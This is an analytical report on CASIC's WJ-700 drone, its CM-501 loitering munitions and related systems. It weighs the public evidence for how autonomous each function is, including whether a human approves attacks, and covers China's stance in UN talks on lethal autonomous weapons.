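# CASIC's military drones and loitering munitions, and how autonomous they are said to be

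## Who builds CASIC's drones, and how to read claims of autonomy

The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC) is a Chinese state-owned group that mainly makes missiles. It also builds military drones, which are uncrewed aircraft that are steered remotely or fly themselves. The best known is the WJ-700, a jet drone that CASIC offers for launching missiles. CASIC also sells loitering munitions (chiefly the CM-501 family), which can circle over an area while searching for a target, then dive on it and explode. Two other state groups work in the same field: the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes rockets, satellites and drones, and the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes defence electronics. All three advertise drones that do part of their work without a person. How large a part is hard to establish, because almost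 everything public about these weapons comes from the manufacturers, Chinese state media or trade fairs.

### A cruise missile designer that added drones

CASIC divides its design work among large organisations called academies. The Third Academy designs cruise missiles and most of the group's drones. According to Janes' *Airshow China 2021*, the academy's commercial arm is Hiwing General Aviation Equipment, which markets the WJ-700. The aircraft themselves come from the academy's UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone) Technology Institute, which Janes says worked on cruise missiles before it took up drones.

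A cruise missile is already a small pilotless aeroplane, with wings, an engine and an autopilot that keeps it on course over a long distance, so an organisation that can build one has much of what it needs to build a fast drone. It still has to add a way to recover the aircraft, a structure and an engine that last for many flights, and a radio link through which an operator can watch and intervene. Shephard Media's *WJ-700 flies, as other Chinese UCAVs fight* attributes the drone's missile-like appearance to the academy's original speciality.

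CASIC launched "HIWING" as the parent brand for its drones in November 2012 and made its Third Academy responsible for their research and production. China Daily's *Chinese drone portfolio brand unveiled* (2012) reports a goal of 400 million yuan in annual output, a little over $60 million at the time, and an emphasis on small and medium rotary-wing drones, the lightest carrying a few hundred grams.

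CASIC's drones are still a sideline to its missiles. At the December 2026 air show in Zhuhai, CASIC arranged its stand as five "equipment systems". *China's aerospace giant stages five major equipment systems at Airshow China* (Deng, 2026) lists them as air and missile defence, counter-drone operations, maritime defence, ground strike and unmanned operations. Only the last covers CASIC's own drones. The missiles on show included the HQ-19 and HQ-9BE for air defence and the CM-401, CM-802B, CM-103 and YJ-12E for use against ships. A company spokesperson said that the CM-802 line alone had gone through more than three decades of successive versions. Stand space is not a measure of revenue, and because a company may give a young business more room than its sales justify, the display may, if anything, overstate the size of the drone business.

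The missile background also affects how CASIC describes its drones. Its spokespeople told Deng that the exhibition was more about integrating systems and coordinating them across domains than about single weapons. Such claims are hard to check. If a company says that a "system" finds and strikes a target, an aircraft may find the target, people in a command vehicle may choose it, and a missile may then fly to the coordinates it receives.

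### The Zhuhai Airshow

The China International Aviation and Aerospace Exhibition, or Airshow China, has been held in the southern city of Zhuhai since 1996, normally every two years. The sixteenth edition runs from 7 to 13 December 2026. People's Daily's *China's flagship airshow opens with advanced military equipment making public debuts* (2026) reports more than 1,100 exhibitors and over 170 aircraft. China Military Online's *Press conference held for 16th China International Aviation and Aerospace Exhibition* (2026) reports that the organisers, speaking before the show, cited nearly 50 countries and regions and more than 3,000 exhibits, about a tenth of them new.

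The Zhuhai show matters so much because there are few other sources. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish few details of the weapons they buy, and makers do not publish their test results. At Zhuhai, foreigners can at least photograph a weapon up close, read the placard and question a salesman. The state aircraft maker AVIC counted 43 Chinese-developed drones among the exhibits at the 2022 show, Kadidal and Parakala (2022) reported for Janes.

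The Chinese armed forces also use the Zhuhai air show to display strength at home and abroad "with an eye on exports", in the words of Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026), and foreign military delegations attend. A company that hopes to sell to them naturally brings the version it is free to sell. Chan, covering the 2018 show for the South China Morning Post, described the CM-401 on display as the export version of an anti-ship missile already serving in Chinese coastal defence. Air-to-air missiles follow the same pattern. DefenseMirror's *China Unveils Missiles, Guided Bombs for Stealth Jets at Zhuhai Airshow* describes the PL-10E and PL-15E at the show, while Chinese fighters carry the domestic PL-10 and PL-15. *Technological Developments in China's Military Forces* (2024), from the Israeli institute INSS, reports that the J-35A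 stealth fighter on show appears to be the model meant for export, and that the model for aircraft carriers was absent.

An exhibit at Zhuhai is weak evidence about the PLA's own arsenal. The Chinese version of a drone may have better sensors or software than the one on display, or the PLA may never have ordered the drone at all. AIN's *China Carefully Controls Zhuhai Show Displays* (2016) reports that a former US defence official who visited that year remarked on how many Chinese programmes seemed to overlap. Some of the overlapping designs may never find a customer.

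Not everything at the show is for sale. In 2026 the PLA Air Force demonstrated its own drones, including the GJ-12. But People's Daily took even its list of the GJ-12's missions from information provided at the exhibition. The show is most useful to someone who compares one edition with the next. Frantzman, in *China, Russia claim to showcase hi-tech weapons at Zhuhai Airshow*, calls such events a chance to see which weapons teased in earlier years are actually being produced.

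### Autonomy, one function at a time

Salesmen and newspapers tend to call a whole drone "autonomous". The word makes better sense applied to one task at a time, and for an armed drone there are five worth separating:

- taking off and landing;
- navigation, which means following a route, and perhaps holding to it when an enemy jams the satellite signal;
- dividing tasks among several drones, which is what makes a group of them a swarm and not just many drones flown separately;
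- recognising targets, where software compares what the camera or radar picks up with the kinds of object it has learned to label;
- deciding to attack.

Success at one autonomous task is weak evidence of success at others. Cruise missiles have navigated by themselves for decades, so there is little reason to doubt a cruise missile designer's claim that its drone can too. It is much harder to tell a military truck under a net from a civilian one through haze.

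In an invented example, an army sends six drones to find a mobile radar somewhere in 600 square kilometres of hills. An operator presses a button, and the drones take off by themselves, fly to the area and split it into six blocks of 100 square kilometres. When one turns back with engine trouble, the other five redraw the blocks at 120 square kilometres each on their own. After forty minutes, one of them films a truck with a dish on its roof. Its software labels the truck a radar vehicle with 91 percent confidence, and the drone sends the picture to the operator and circles. The operator sees that the truck is a television van and rejects it, and the drone goes back to searching. Later another drone finds the real radar, the operator approves the target, and the drone dives at it.

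Everything in that story was automatic except the decision to attack. This is called having a "human in the loop": the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. If the maker added one rule to the software, so that any label above 90 percent led straight to an attack, the weapon would destroy the television van. The airframe, camera and brochure would be the same, and so would any film of six drones dividing up a search area. A viewer can therefore learn almost nothing from such film about whether the software contains that rule.

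Real cases are less clear-cut. The operator in the example sees only the pictures that the software has selected and, with a dozen arriving every minute, could start approving by reflex. Radio links also fail, especially under jamming, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact will circle, return home or go on to attack. Automatic homing can sound more alarming than it is. If a person selects a vehicle on a screen and the munition then steers itself into it, the person still made the decision, as with many ordinary guided missiles.

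China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which its diplomats submitted to UN talks in Geneva, also considers autonomy by function. It takes each step of the kill chain separately, from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage, and holds that autonomy outside the chain, as in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern. It calls a weapon "unacceptable" if it is lethal, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. China suggested banning only systems with all five traits, so the drones with the 90 percent rule would be allowed as long as somebody could call them back. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, seven European states preferred to ban any lethal system operating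 completely outside human control. Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, judged the Chinese threshold extremely high, though the Chinese delegates they interviewed did not think it narrow. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to the Reuters story carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One drone attacking one truck might not count as a "major" action. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi asking that AI always remain under human control and mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of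 military AI*, noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

### How strong is the evidence?

Evidence about these weapons falls into roughly five levels, from weakest to strongest: a brochure or model, a company statement, a filmed test, a confirmed sale, and observed service.

A brochure or a scale model shows that a company would like to sell something, and the figures printed on it may be what the company hopes to achieve. Liang and Fan (2026), in *China's homegrown aviation prowess on full display at Airshow China 2026*, mention several concept aircraft that were present only as models. The WJ-700 began that way in 2018, as a large concept model with specifications from Hiwing. A company statement is somewhat better evidence, at least when it commits the company to a definite event. In January 2021 Hiwing announced on the social network WeChat that the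 WJ-700 had made its first flight, and Janes printed Hiwing's photograph of the aircraft at an undisclosed location. This is better evidence than a model, but all of it came from the seller. When the state-owned Global Times quotes a CASIC spokesperson, the claim is still a company statement, and repeating it adds no evidence.

A filmed test shows that a drone or munition flew, or hit something, at least once. But the maker picks the footage, and viewers don't see the failed attempts or learn whether the crew knew beforehand where the target was. A confirmed sale, where the buyer or an independent record names the type, shows that a customer who could ask for a trial was willing to pay, though low prices and politics also sell weapons. Observed service, where outsiders photograph the weapon with a military unit or identify its wreckage after an attack, is the strongest evidence, but its reliability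 still depends on the observer. Liang and Fan credit the J-10CE, a Chinese export fighter, with combat success abroad in 2025, but they were writing for the Global Times from a fair where the jet's maker was showing it to buyers.

A reader has to apply this ranking to each function separately. Several armies may use a drone even though the only evidence that it picks its own targets is one line in a brochure. Take-offs and landings happen in the open, where anyone with a camera can record them. The decision to attack leaves hardly any trace, because film of a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it. Better evidence would be footage of the operator's console in use, a buyer's account of how its crews train, or software recovered from a munition that failed to explode.

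## The WJ-700 jet drone and the network built around it

CASIC's earlier jet drones, the WJ-500, WJ-600 and WJ-600A/D, looked like cruise missiles, and crews launched them from vehicles. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) write on Oryx, a blog that tracks military equipment, that the WJ-600A/D takes off with a rocket booster and lands by parachute. It can carry two CM-502KG missiles, each with an 11 kg warhead and a range of up to 25 km (Oryx, 2021). A drone like this needs no runway, but before it can fly again somebody has to fetch it, repack the parachute and fit a new rocket.

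With the WJ-700, CASIC moved to a more ordinary aircraft, with long wings and retractable wheels. It calls the drone Lieying, or Falcon.

### From concept model to product family

CASIC says development began in March 2018, according to Zhao's *Maiden test flight proves successful for new drone* (2021). Army Recognition's *EDEX 2025* tentatively dates the start to around 2012 and the finished design to 2016. The earlier dates would help explain how CASIC had a large model ready for the Zhuhai show in November 2018. FlightGlobal could not establish at the show how far development had progressed or whether Chinese forces already had the drone.

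In August 2020 an uncredited, poorly lit photograph of a similar aircraft spread on Chinese social media. Wong (2020) matched its air intake, wing, nose and engine nozzle to the 2018 model. The WJ-700 first flew on 11 January 2021, at an airport in northeast China that CASIC did not name. FlightGlobal wrote only that the flight "appears" to have happened, because the pictures then available showed people holding a celebratory banner but no aircraft in the air. According to *China's WJ-700 drone completes maiden flight, 'creates new drone combat pattern'* (Deng and Liu, 2021), the Third Academy said that the drone would go into combat use after further system-level tests.

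Less than nine months after that flight, a short time for an armed aircraft, CASIC showed what Janes called a production-ready version at the 2021 Zhuhai show. CASIC had said in January that it still had to test the drone's reconnaissance and combat abilities, so "production-ready" may describe the airframe better than the whole weapon. By the 2022 show the drone had a new Chinese-made engine and more carbon fibre, and Ma Hongzhong, the chief engineer of CASIC's drones, called it "very mature" (Cao, Liu and Fan, 2022, *China's WJ-700 UAS debuts at Airshow with more powerful technologies*). At the December 2026 show CASIC presents the WJ-700 as a series, with reconnaissance models and a version called the WJ-700S.

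### The published figures

Nearly all the numbers come from CASIC's staff, its stand at the Zhuhai air show or its press statements. Scramble's *First flight of WJ-700 Lieying* adds a figure for the wingspan.

| Property | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 3,500 kg | Zhao, Janes, FlightGlobal |
| Endurance | up to 20 hours | Zhao, Janes, FlightGlobal |
| Speed | 500–600 km/h in normal use, 700 km/h at most | Zhao |
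| Operational ceiling | 12 km | Zhao, Scramble |
| Size | wingspan about 22 m, length 9–10 m | Scramble, Janes |
| Engine | turbofan | Zhao, Janes |
| Weapon mountings | four, two under each wing | FlightGlobal |

The top speed is well below the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at 12 km.

Liu Liu, the WJ-700's chief designer, told Zhao that the drone's take-off weight, which includes the airframe and fuel, is 3,500 kg. Some accounts mistakenly give that figure as the payload, the weight of weapons and equipment it can carry. Air Recognition puts the payload at a little over 800 kg and Army Recognition at about 840 kg, roughly a quarter of the take-off weight. Army Recognition also gives a take-off weight of up to 3.8 tonnes, which might be for a later version.

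The WJ-700 probably cannot fly for 20 hours when fully armed with 800 kg of weapons. Once an aircraft is at its maximum weight, each extra kilogram of missile means one kilogram less of fuel, and CASIC does not specify a weapon load for its endurance figure.

Sources also disagree about the engine. A turbojet sends all its air through the hot core, while a turbofan sends some around it, which saves fuel at the speeds this drone flies. Scramble called the WJ-700 turbojet-powered, as did Wong in *China's WJ-700 Falcon armed reconnaissance UAV makes maiden flight*. But three days after the flight Liu told Zhao that it had a high-bypass turbofan, which sends most of its air around the core, and as the drone's designer Liu is the better authority. Twenty hours in the air would also be hard to reach with a turbojet. The confusion may come from an early design. Army Recognition links the drone to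 the WP11, which it calls a turbofan, although "WP" is the Chinese prefix for turbojets. The engine at the 2022 show was a turbofan with one ton of thrust.

Chinese state television gave the WJ-700's ceiling as 15 km, while Ma had earlier given 12 km. Ma's figure was the operating ceiling, and the higher one may be what a lightly loaded aircraft can reach.

### What speed and height are worth

Suppose a mobile missile launcher fires from a spot 600 km away and then drives off at 60 km/h. A WJ-700 cruising at 600 km/h arrives after an hour, when the launcher can be at most 60 km from where it fired. A propeller drone flying at 300 km/h takes two hours, and by then the launcher may have driven 120 km. The slower drone therefore has to search an area of about 45,000 square kilometres, four times the 11,000 or so that the WJ-700 has to search.

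Flying higher extends the sensors' line of sight, since the horizon is about 390 km away from an altitude of 12 km and 280 km away from 6 km. It also extends the range of weapons, because a bomb or missile released high and fast has more energy and can travel farther. Cao and colleagues give a range of 50 to 80 km for weapons dropped from the WJ-700.

Ma told state television that the drone's ceiling would put it beyond typical anti-aircraft fire, as South China Morning Post's *New Chinese spy drone 'will make combat scenes in the movies a reality'* reported in October 2021. That ceiling is out of reach for guns and the shoulder-launched missiles common in poorer countries' wars, but long-range air defence missiles, including those CASIC itself sells, reach well above 15 km and can hit a large aircraft flying straight at 600 km/h without much difficulty.

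Whether the drone can stay out of reach therefore depends on which missile it carries. The missiles shown with it in 2018 were the C701, the C705KD, which is an anti-ship missile, and the CM-102, an anti-radiation missile, which homes on enemy radar signals. Army Recognition gives the C-705 a range of around 170 km. It also lists the CM-502KG, which has a range of 25 km. CASIC's new short-range air defence vehicle, the FK-2000A, can hit targets up to 35 km away, so a WJ-700 would have to fly within that distance to use the CM-502KG.

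Still, the WJ-700's heavier missiles set it apart. Defense Update noted in 2018 that other drones of its class were limited to fairly light weapons. The military commentator Fu Qianshao said in a broadcast that the Chinese air force's propeller-driven GJ-3A and GJ-3B mostly carry munitions of 50 to 100 kg, as reported in *第十六届中国航展明日开幕 多款国产先进无人机集中亮相* (吴, 符 and 杨, 2026).

The WJ-700 burns more fuel per hour at higher speeds. By Army Recognition's figures, slowing from 600 to 400 km/h extends its endurance from 20 hours to 26, but makers of propeller drones of similar weight often advertise more than 26 hours. A propeller drone would therefore be better for watching one border crossing all day and night.

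### One aircraft finds, another fires

At the 2021 show, CASIC presented the WJ-700 as part of an "unmanned combat system", its name for a network of drones, missiles and command links meant to carry out the whole kill chain. The other main aircraft was the Tianying, a tailless drone shaped to reflect little radar energy. According to Janes, the Tianying would find targets and the WJ-700 would fire missiles at them from a distance.

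In outline, a strike would begin with the Tianying flying into defended airspace and locating a target such as an air defence radar. It would send the position back through a satellite, through another aircraft or straight to a ground station. A WJ-700 waiting outside the defences would receive the position and launch a missile, even if its own sensors had never detected the radar. If the Tianying were still there afterwards, it would film the damage.

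The division makes sense because missiles hanging under a wing reflect radar waves and make the aircraft hard to hide. But it makes every strike depend on the radio links. Kelvin Wong of Janes told the South China Morning Post that the system was ambitious, that technical problems remained, and that a capable enemy could weaken it by electronic means. Wong also thought CASIC had most or all of the components and that they looked mature enough for use in the foreseeable future.

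The Tianying is poorly documented, and its name causes confusion. It is usually translated as "Sky Hawk", but Air Recognition also uses that name for a family that includes the SH-1, a small catapult-launched drone with a speed of about 145 km/h, and some lists apply it to the old WJ-600. A figure for "the Sky Hawk" can be attributed to the stealth drone only if the source also mentions a flying wing or the Chinese name.

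In early 2018, CASIC announced that the Tianying had flown three times, first around December 2017, but released only blurred pictures, according to the blogger Henri K. in *Henri K take on the flying wing UAV*. In February 2024, the state broadcaster CCTV showed film of it in the air. Kadidal, in *Enhanced Chinese Sky Hawk stealth UAV takes to flight*, took this as the start of tests of an improved version. The aircraft in the film had larger control surfaces than the one at the 2018 show and a new antenna, and it flew with its wheels down, which is normal in early testing (Kadidal, 2024). Air Recognition says the film dates from 2017. If so, the lowered wheels would fit a first flight just as well, and CASIC could have changed the design between the filming and the 2018 show. The film proves that a Tianying has flown, but it doesn't show whether CASIC later improved the aircraft, nor does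 it show one passing a target to a WJ-700.

### The 2026 version

The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily described a different arrangement on 6 December 2026, the day before the Zhuhai show opened. In *航天科工全域攻防装备五大体系亮相中国航展* (付, 2026), the WJ-700 series is the core of the system, and the Tianying does not appear. Reconnaissance WJ-700s are the "information hub" and carry high-resolution cameras and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. The WJ-700S monitors large areas of air and sea. The rest of the network consists of missiles, command links and a new low-cost attack drone.

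The network could use the cheap drone as a decoy to find an air defence radar. A radar crew that suspects an attack may keep its radar switched off, since a silent radar is hard to locate. The drone can imitate an attack so that the crew switches the radar on and reveals its position. The strike would probably continue with a WJ-700 photographing the spot, a missile or a second cheap drone attacking it, and the WJ-700 photographing it again to check the damage. The 2021 plan risked a stealth aircraft to get close to the target, whereas this one first sends in a drone that is cheap enough to lose.

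No published trial of either version seems to exist. CCTV's 2021 footage showed a WJ-700 carrying missiles, but it did not show a strike on a target found by another drone.

### Which steps are automatic

CASIC's plainest claim, advertised at its stand at the 2018 show, is that the drone can make wheeled take-offs and landings autonomously. By 2022 CASIC had added a self-check and take-off at the press of a button, automatic flight to and from the mission area, and an automatic return. Cao and colleagues wrote that the upgrades "will allow" this and make the flight crew's work easier, so the drone still had a crew. These are company claims, but they are plausible because CASIC also makes cruise missiles. CASIC did not say how well the drone keeps to its route when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

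Descriptions of several drones flying together are vaguer. Ma said in 2022 that the WJ-700, the Tianying and a separate swarm system of small drones could attack alone or cooperate, and 付 writes that the drones can work independently or form a combat group. It is unclear from either statement whether software divides up the tasks. Four crews, each flying one WJ-700 and talking by radio, would fit both descriptions. Ma did claim "precise target selection" for the swarm of small drones, but added that CASIC was still verifying the swarm's key technology.

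A new claim in 2026 is that the WJ-700S can accurately identify radar stations, communication nodes and groups of ships. This could mean that software labels the objects, or that the pictures are sharp enough for an analyst on the ground to identify them. Radar stations are the easiest of the three to identify automatically, because a computer can compare their signals with a library of known types, as air force equipment has done for decades.

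In its public descriptions of the WJ-700, CASIC does not name anyone who must approve an attack, nor does it claim that the aircraft decides by itself. The closest evidence is a 2022 line saying that intelligence from the Tianying is meant to support "command decision-making and fire strikes". This suggests that a commander is involved between reconnaissance and firing, but it falls well short of a rule requiring a commander's approval. The 2026 description includes a "control" step between reconnaissance and strike but does not explain who or what carries it out. In the same article, 付 writes that CASIC's command cabin for coastal defence helps commanders draw up their plans. The company evidently expects people to run that system, and it may simply have left them out of the paragraph about drones.

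Some of the most important automation may be in the missiles. A C-705 flying at 1,000 km/h, a plausible speed for this kind of missile, would take about ten minutes to cover 170 km. In that time, a ship travelling at 55 km/h would move more than 9 km, so the missile has to find it again with its own radar at the end of the flight. If a tanker has sailed into the area, the missile may have to select between the two radar echoes itself, even though a person ordered the launch. This problem is decades old and would be the same if a crewed aircraft had fired the missile.

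### Buyers and users

The older WJ-600A/D has one well-attested customer, Turkmenistan, where two of them appeared in a military parade in October 2016. Mitzer and Oliemans knew of no other country that operated the type when they wrote in 2021. Turkmenistan later turned to Turkish TB2 drones, and Oryx (2021) raised the possibility that trouble with its Chinese drones was the reason. This was a guess based on other countries' experience with a different Chinese type, the CH-4B. Iraq lost eight of its 20 CH-4Bs in crashes within a few years.

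The record for the WJ-700 is thinner. Ma said in November 2022 that CASIC had sold it abroad, but named no buyer. Algeria is the most likely one. Reports of an Algerian order for four go back to July 2022, and in March 2024 several outlets wrote that the country had acquired them. Those later stories are not independent, since Air Recognition and *Algeria enhances aerial capabilities with advanced WJ-700 Falcon UAVs* (Liam, 2024) both rely on a 13 March post by ORCA Military, a social media account. Air Recognition added that the drones were in the final stages of testing. Chakib larbi, a forum moderator, later wrote in *Algeria Algerian Armed Forces* that one had appeared over Algeria. Together, these reports make a sale plausible, but a dated photograph with Algerian markings or a statement from the Algerian defence ministry would be much stronger evidence.

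The evidence for an Egyptian purchase is weaker still. Army Recognition traces the claim to rumours on the Chinese website Sohu in November 2025 that Egypt had decided that June to buy ten WJ-700s for $400 million because Chinese J-10C fighters were too expensive. At $40 million each, the drones would cost about as much as the lowest price quoted for the fighter, so any saving would come mainly from buying ten aircraft instead of forty. CASIC showed the drone at a Cairo arms fair in 2025, but Autonomy Global notes that neither government has confirmed a contract, and Army Recognition knew of no public sighting.

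The WJ-700 is not documented in service with China's own forces. The South China Morning Post called it a key part of the PLA's unmanned combat system, but the newspaper was describing the network that CASIC was advertising. Kadidal cites the US Department of Defense as saying that the drone was "introduced" in 2021, which could refer to its first flight, the air show or entry into service. In August 2026, state media showed the PLA Air Force using the GJ-3A, WZ-10 and WZ-7 drones together, according to *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026). The WJ-700's absence from one film proves little, and the navy or another service could have it under a different designation. But eight years after the first model, the aircraft still appears in public mostly at arms fairs.

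## The CM-501 loitering munitions and the low-cost attack drone

CASIC also sells small jet-powered loitering munitions in the CM-501 missile family. Crews launch them from ground vehicles, and unlike the WJ-700, which flies home after firing its missiles, they don't come back.

### One launcher, two kinds of missile

The CM-501 family debuted in 2012 with the CM-501G, an ordinary guided missile that cannot loiter. Israel had revealed a similar weapon, Jumper, in 2009, and StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2018) describes the CM-501 as one of many Chinese weapons that follow successful Western designs. The CM-501G and Jumper both use a nine-cell launch box. The lighter CM-501GA later replaced the CM-501G. Novichkov's *PLA set to adopt new tactical missile system* reports that the manufacturer claims a typical miss distance of under a metre against fixed targets and a hit rate above 90 percent against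 moving ones.

The loitering versions are the CM-501X and the smaller CM-501XA. Army Recognition's *New precision strike missile system appears at AirShow China 2018* (2018) describes a single vehicle that can fire both the ordinary and the loitering missiles and also handles reconnaissance, command and damage assessment. Novichkov reports that another vehicle has a 12-cell launcher that takes the CM-501GA and CM-501XA in any mix. The sellers advertise vertical launch, which would let a vehicle parked behind a building fire in any direction without turning. This could explain the upright position of the missile containers, which Army Recognition's *Chinese army to adopt new mobile missile system* (2019) calls "puzzling".

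Most of the published figures come from arms fairs. Army Recognition's *EDEX 2023* (2023) gives figures for the CM-501X shown in Egypt, and GBP's *China offering advanced systems* covers the CM-501XA at an earlier edition of the same fair. *CM-501*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives the warhead weight of the first missile.

| Version | Kind | Launch weight | Warhead | Reach | Flight time | Reported by |
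|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-501G | ordinary | 150 kg | 40 kg | 70 km | not given | StrategyPage, *CM-501* |
| CM-501GA | ordinary | over 100 kg | 20 kg | 5–40 km | not given | Novichkov |
| CM-501X | loitering | about 170 kg | 20 kg | about 70 km | up to 50 minutes | Army Recognition |
| CM-501XA | loitering | 90 kg, or over 100 kg | 8.5–9 kg | 70 km or more | 30–40 minutes | Army Recognition, GBP |

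### From launch to dive

A solid rocket booster launches the CM-501X from its container, and a small turbojet then takes over. The munition needs no human operator for these steps or for the flight to its search area, which it navigates using satellite signals and measurements of its own movements (inertial navigation).

The munition circles the area while its sensor searches for a target such as a command vehicle or an armoured vehicle, the two examples Army Recognition gives. In the version with a television camera, the munition would radio the picture to an operator, who would mark a vehicle on the screen. The seeker, the sensor in the nose that guides the final attack, would then keep that vehicle in view while the munition dived. A second munition could film the result and attack again if the first had missed.

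Engineers call this "lock-on after launch" because the seeker starts tracking its target only once the missile is in the air. A soldier firing a simple anti-tank missile aims at a visible tank and locks on before pulling the trigger. A CM-501 crew can't do that, because the target may be behind a hill 40 km away. The term doesn't specify who or what chose the target. An operator may have marked it on the screen, or software may have matched it to a stored target type.

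StrategyPage gives the clearest account of a human operator, who sits in a separate vehicle "like a Hummer" and uses the circling CM-501XA to spot targets for the ordinary CM-501GA missiles. This makes some sense because the CM-501GA's warhead is more than twice as heavy as the CM-501XA's. But the arrangement works only out to 40 km, and beyond that the CM-501XA has to attack the target itself.

StrategyPage is a commentary site and doesn't say how it learned this. The exhibition reports mention command equipment, so it is fairly safe to assume that the system has an operator. One report lists "instant strike" among the weapon's functions, but none says that a person has to approve the attack. CASIC has not said publicly whether the munition can attack without an operator.

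Israel has shown that people can steer this sort of weapon in combat. Its Tamuz missile carries a camera and a radio link, and according to StrategyPage, trained crews fired more than 250 of them in the 2014 Gaza war. The CM-501 has no comparable public record of use in combat.

### Forty minutes over the target

The CM-501X loiters at Mach 0.3 to 0.4, or about 370 to 490 km/h near the ground. At that speed it covers 70 km in roughly 9 to 11 minutes. It can fly for 50 minutes, which leaves about 40 minutes above the target area.

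Suppose a scout reports a rocket launcher 70 km away, and the launcher drives off at 60 km/h. When the munition arrives ten minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 km of the reported spot, an area of about 310 square kilometres. If the camera covers a strip 1 km wide, a munition flying at 400 km/h can search about 270 square kilometres in its 40 minutes. It has a fair chance of finding a launcher that has stopped to hide, but a poorer chance if the launcher is still moving.

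The time is also useful once the munition has found a possible target. In a moderately banked turn at 400 km/h, it flies a circle a little over 4 km across in about two minutes. An operator who is unsure about a truck can look at it from the other side, ask a superior, or wait for a bus to drive past. An ordinary missile flying at, say, 700 km/h would cover 40 km in three and a half minutes and could not circle while an operator decided. The munition is slow enough for a person to decide carefully, so its designers would have had little need to automate the decision just to save time.

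Firing many munitions at once can remove that advantage. If a crew fires all 12 munitions from a launcher together and two operators share the work, each has six video feeds to watch. Twelve CM-501XAs fired one after another, each spending 30 minutes over the area, could keep it under surveillance for six hours, which would suit the "blockade" role that Army Recognition lists for the larger CM-501X. This would require scheduled launches and patient operators, but no cooperation between the munitions.

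The 70 km figure suggests that the weapon depends on a radio link, because a CM-501X could fly 300 to 400 km in 50 minutes. Army Recognition calls the 70 km a "control radius", which may mean how far away the operator can receive the picture and send commands. It could also mean the radius of the area the weapon can dominate, or the distance that leaves enough time to search. GBP uses "combat radius" for the same figure on the CM-501XA.

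### When the radio link fails

Loitering gives an enemy more time to jam the link. An operator who has already marked the target may no longer need the link, because the seeker can finish the attack by itself. At long range it probably has to. At 70 km, the curve of the earth hides anything lower than about 400 m from an antenna near the ground, so without a relay the vehicle loses contact during the last seconds of the dive.

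Losing the link during the search is more serious. The munition could keep circling until contact returns, crash in an empty area, dive at a fixed point the crew chose before launch, or attack whatever its software recognises. Only in the last case would the weapon select its own target. It isn't clear from the public descriptions which of these CASIC chose.

How much the CM-501X needs a human operator depends heavily on its seeker. Army Recognition lists television, infrared, passive radar, and a combination of infrared imaging with millimetre-wave radar. Television and infrared seekers give an operator a picture to judge. A passive radar seeker detects enemy radar signals and can steer the munition towards them without a picture or a link to the operator. A crew could load the signal of a particular radar type, choose an area, and let the munition attack the first match. This is the easiest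 form of independent attack to build, and it needs nothing that most people would call AI. Versions with television and passive radar seekers may look nearly identical on an exhibition stand, so appearance may not show how much each needs an operator.

If satellite navigation is jammed, the munition can fall back on inertial navigation, but small errors build up over time, so a weapon that circles for 40 minutes drifts further off than a missile that flies for four. An operator with a working video link could correct for this by looking at the ground.

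### What the "M" adds

CASIC first showed the CM-501X/M publicly at the December 2026 air show in Zhuhai. 付 calls it a medium-to-long-range "hunter in the air" that tolerates harsh conditions, needs little support, and can fight alone or in coordination with others. CASIC has not said what the M stands for or given the new version's range, weight or flight time.

Army Recognition already listed "cooperative attack" among the CM-501X's functions in 2023, so coordination is not new. As with the WJ-700, human crews could be doing the coordinating. "Medium-to-long-range" may mean a range of more than 70 km, since Army Recognition described short-range reconnaissance in 2023. But it also claimed a "long-range" strike capability in the same account, and companies use such labels loosely.

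Judging by its name, the CM-501X/M is probably an upgraded CM-501X. In the same article, 付 describes the HQ-17AE/G, whose name also has a slash, as an upgrade of an existing air defence missile, the HQ-17AE. It is unknown what CASIC changed on the CM-501X, but it could be a better sensor, a new engine or a cheaper production method.

### A cheap drone that draws fire

The other new weapon is the low-cost, high-speed one-way attack drone from CASIC's unmanned combat system. 付 writes that it can imitate attacks, carry out real ones, and use up the enemy's air defence missiles.

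A convincing decoy has to fly about as fast as the weapon it imitates, because a radar crew can often tell a propeller drone from a cruise missile by its slower speed. It also needs a radar echo of roughly the right strength, which a simple reflector can provide. Beyond that, it only has to follow a planned route. The deception works if the radar crew, who have to decide within minutes, judge the decoy to be worth firing a missile at.

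According to 付, CASIC's own HQ-9BE air defence system can guide 16 missiles against 8 targets at once, or two missiles per target. If 24 cheap drones arrive together, one such system can engage only a third of them at first. Even if only six carry warheads, the crew doesn't know which. The attackers have to agree on an arrival time and launch from enough vehicles, but the drones don't need to communicate, recognise anything or depart from a preset plan.

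A defence that shoots down every drone may still spend more than the attacker. China.com's *伊朗廉价无人机，逼出美国“半价爱国者”* (2026) puts Iran's Shahed one-way drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each and the American Patriot PAC-3 interceptor at about $4 million, so one interceptor costs as much as 80 to 200 drones. This comparison slightly overstates the attacker's advantage because it leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit, and a power station is worth more than a missile. Defenders can also switch to guns, jammers and cheaper interceptors, which CASIC was selling at the same show.

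How far this arithmetic applies to CASIC's drone is unknown, because the company has published no price, range, speed, warhead weight or production figure. 付 doesn't name the drone. "Low-cost" could mean the price of a car or a tenth of the price of a cruise missile.

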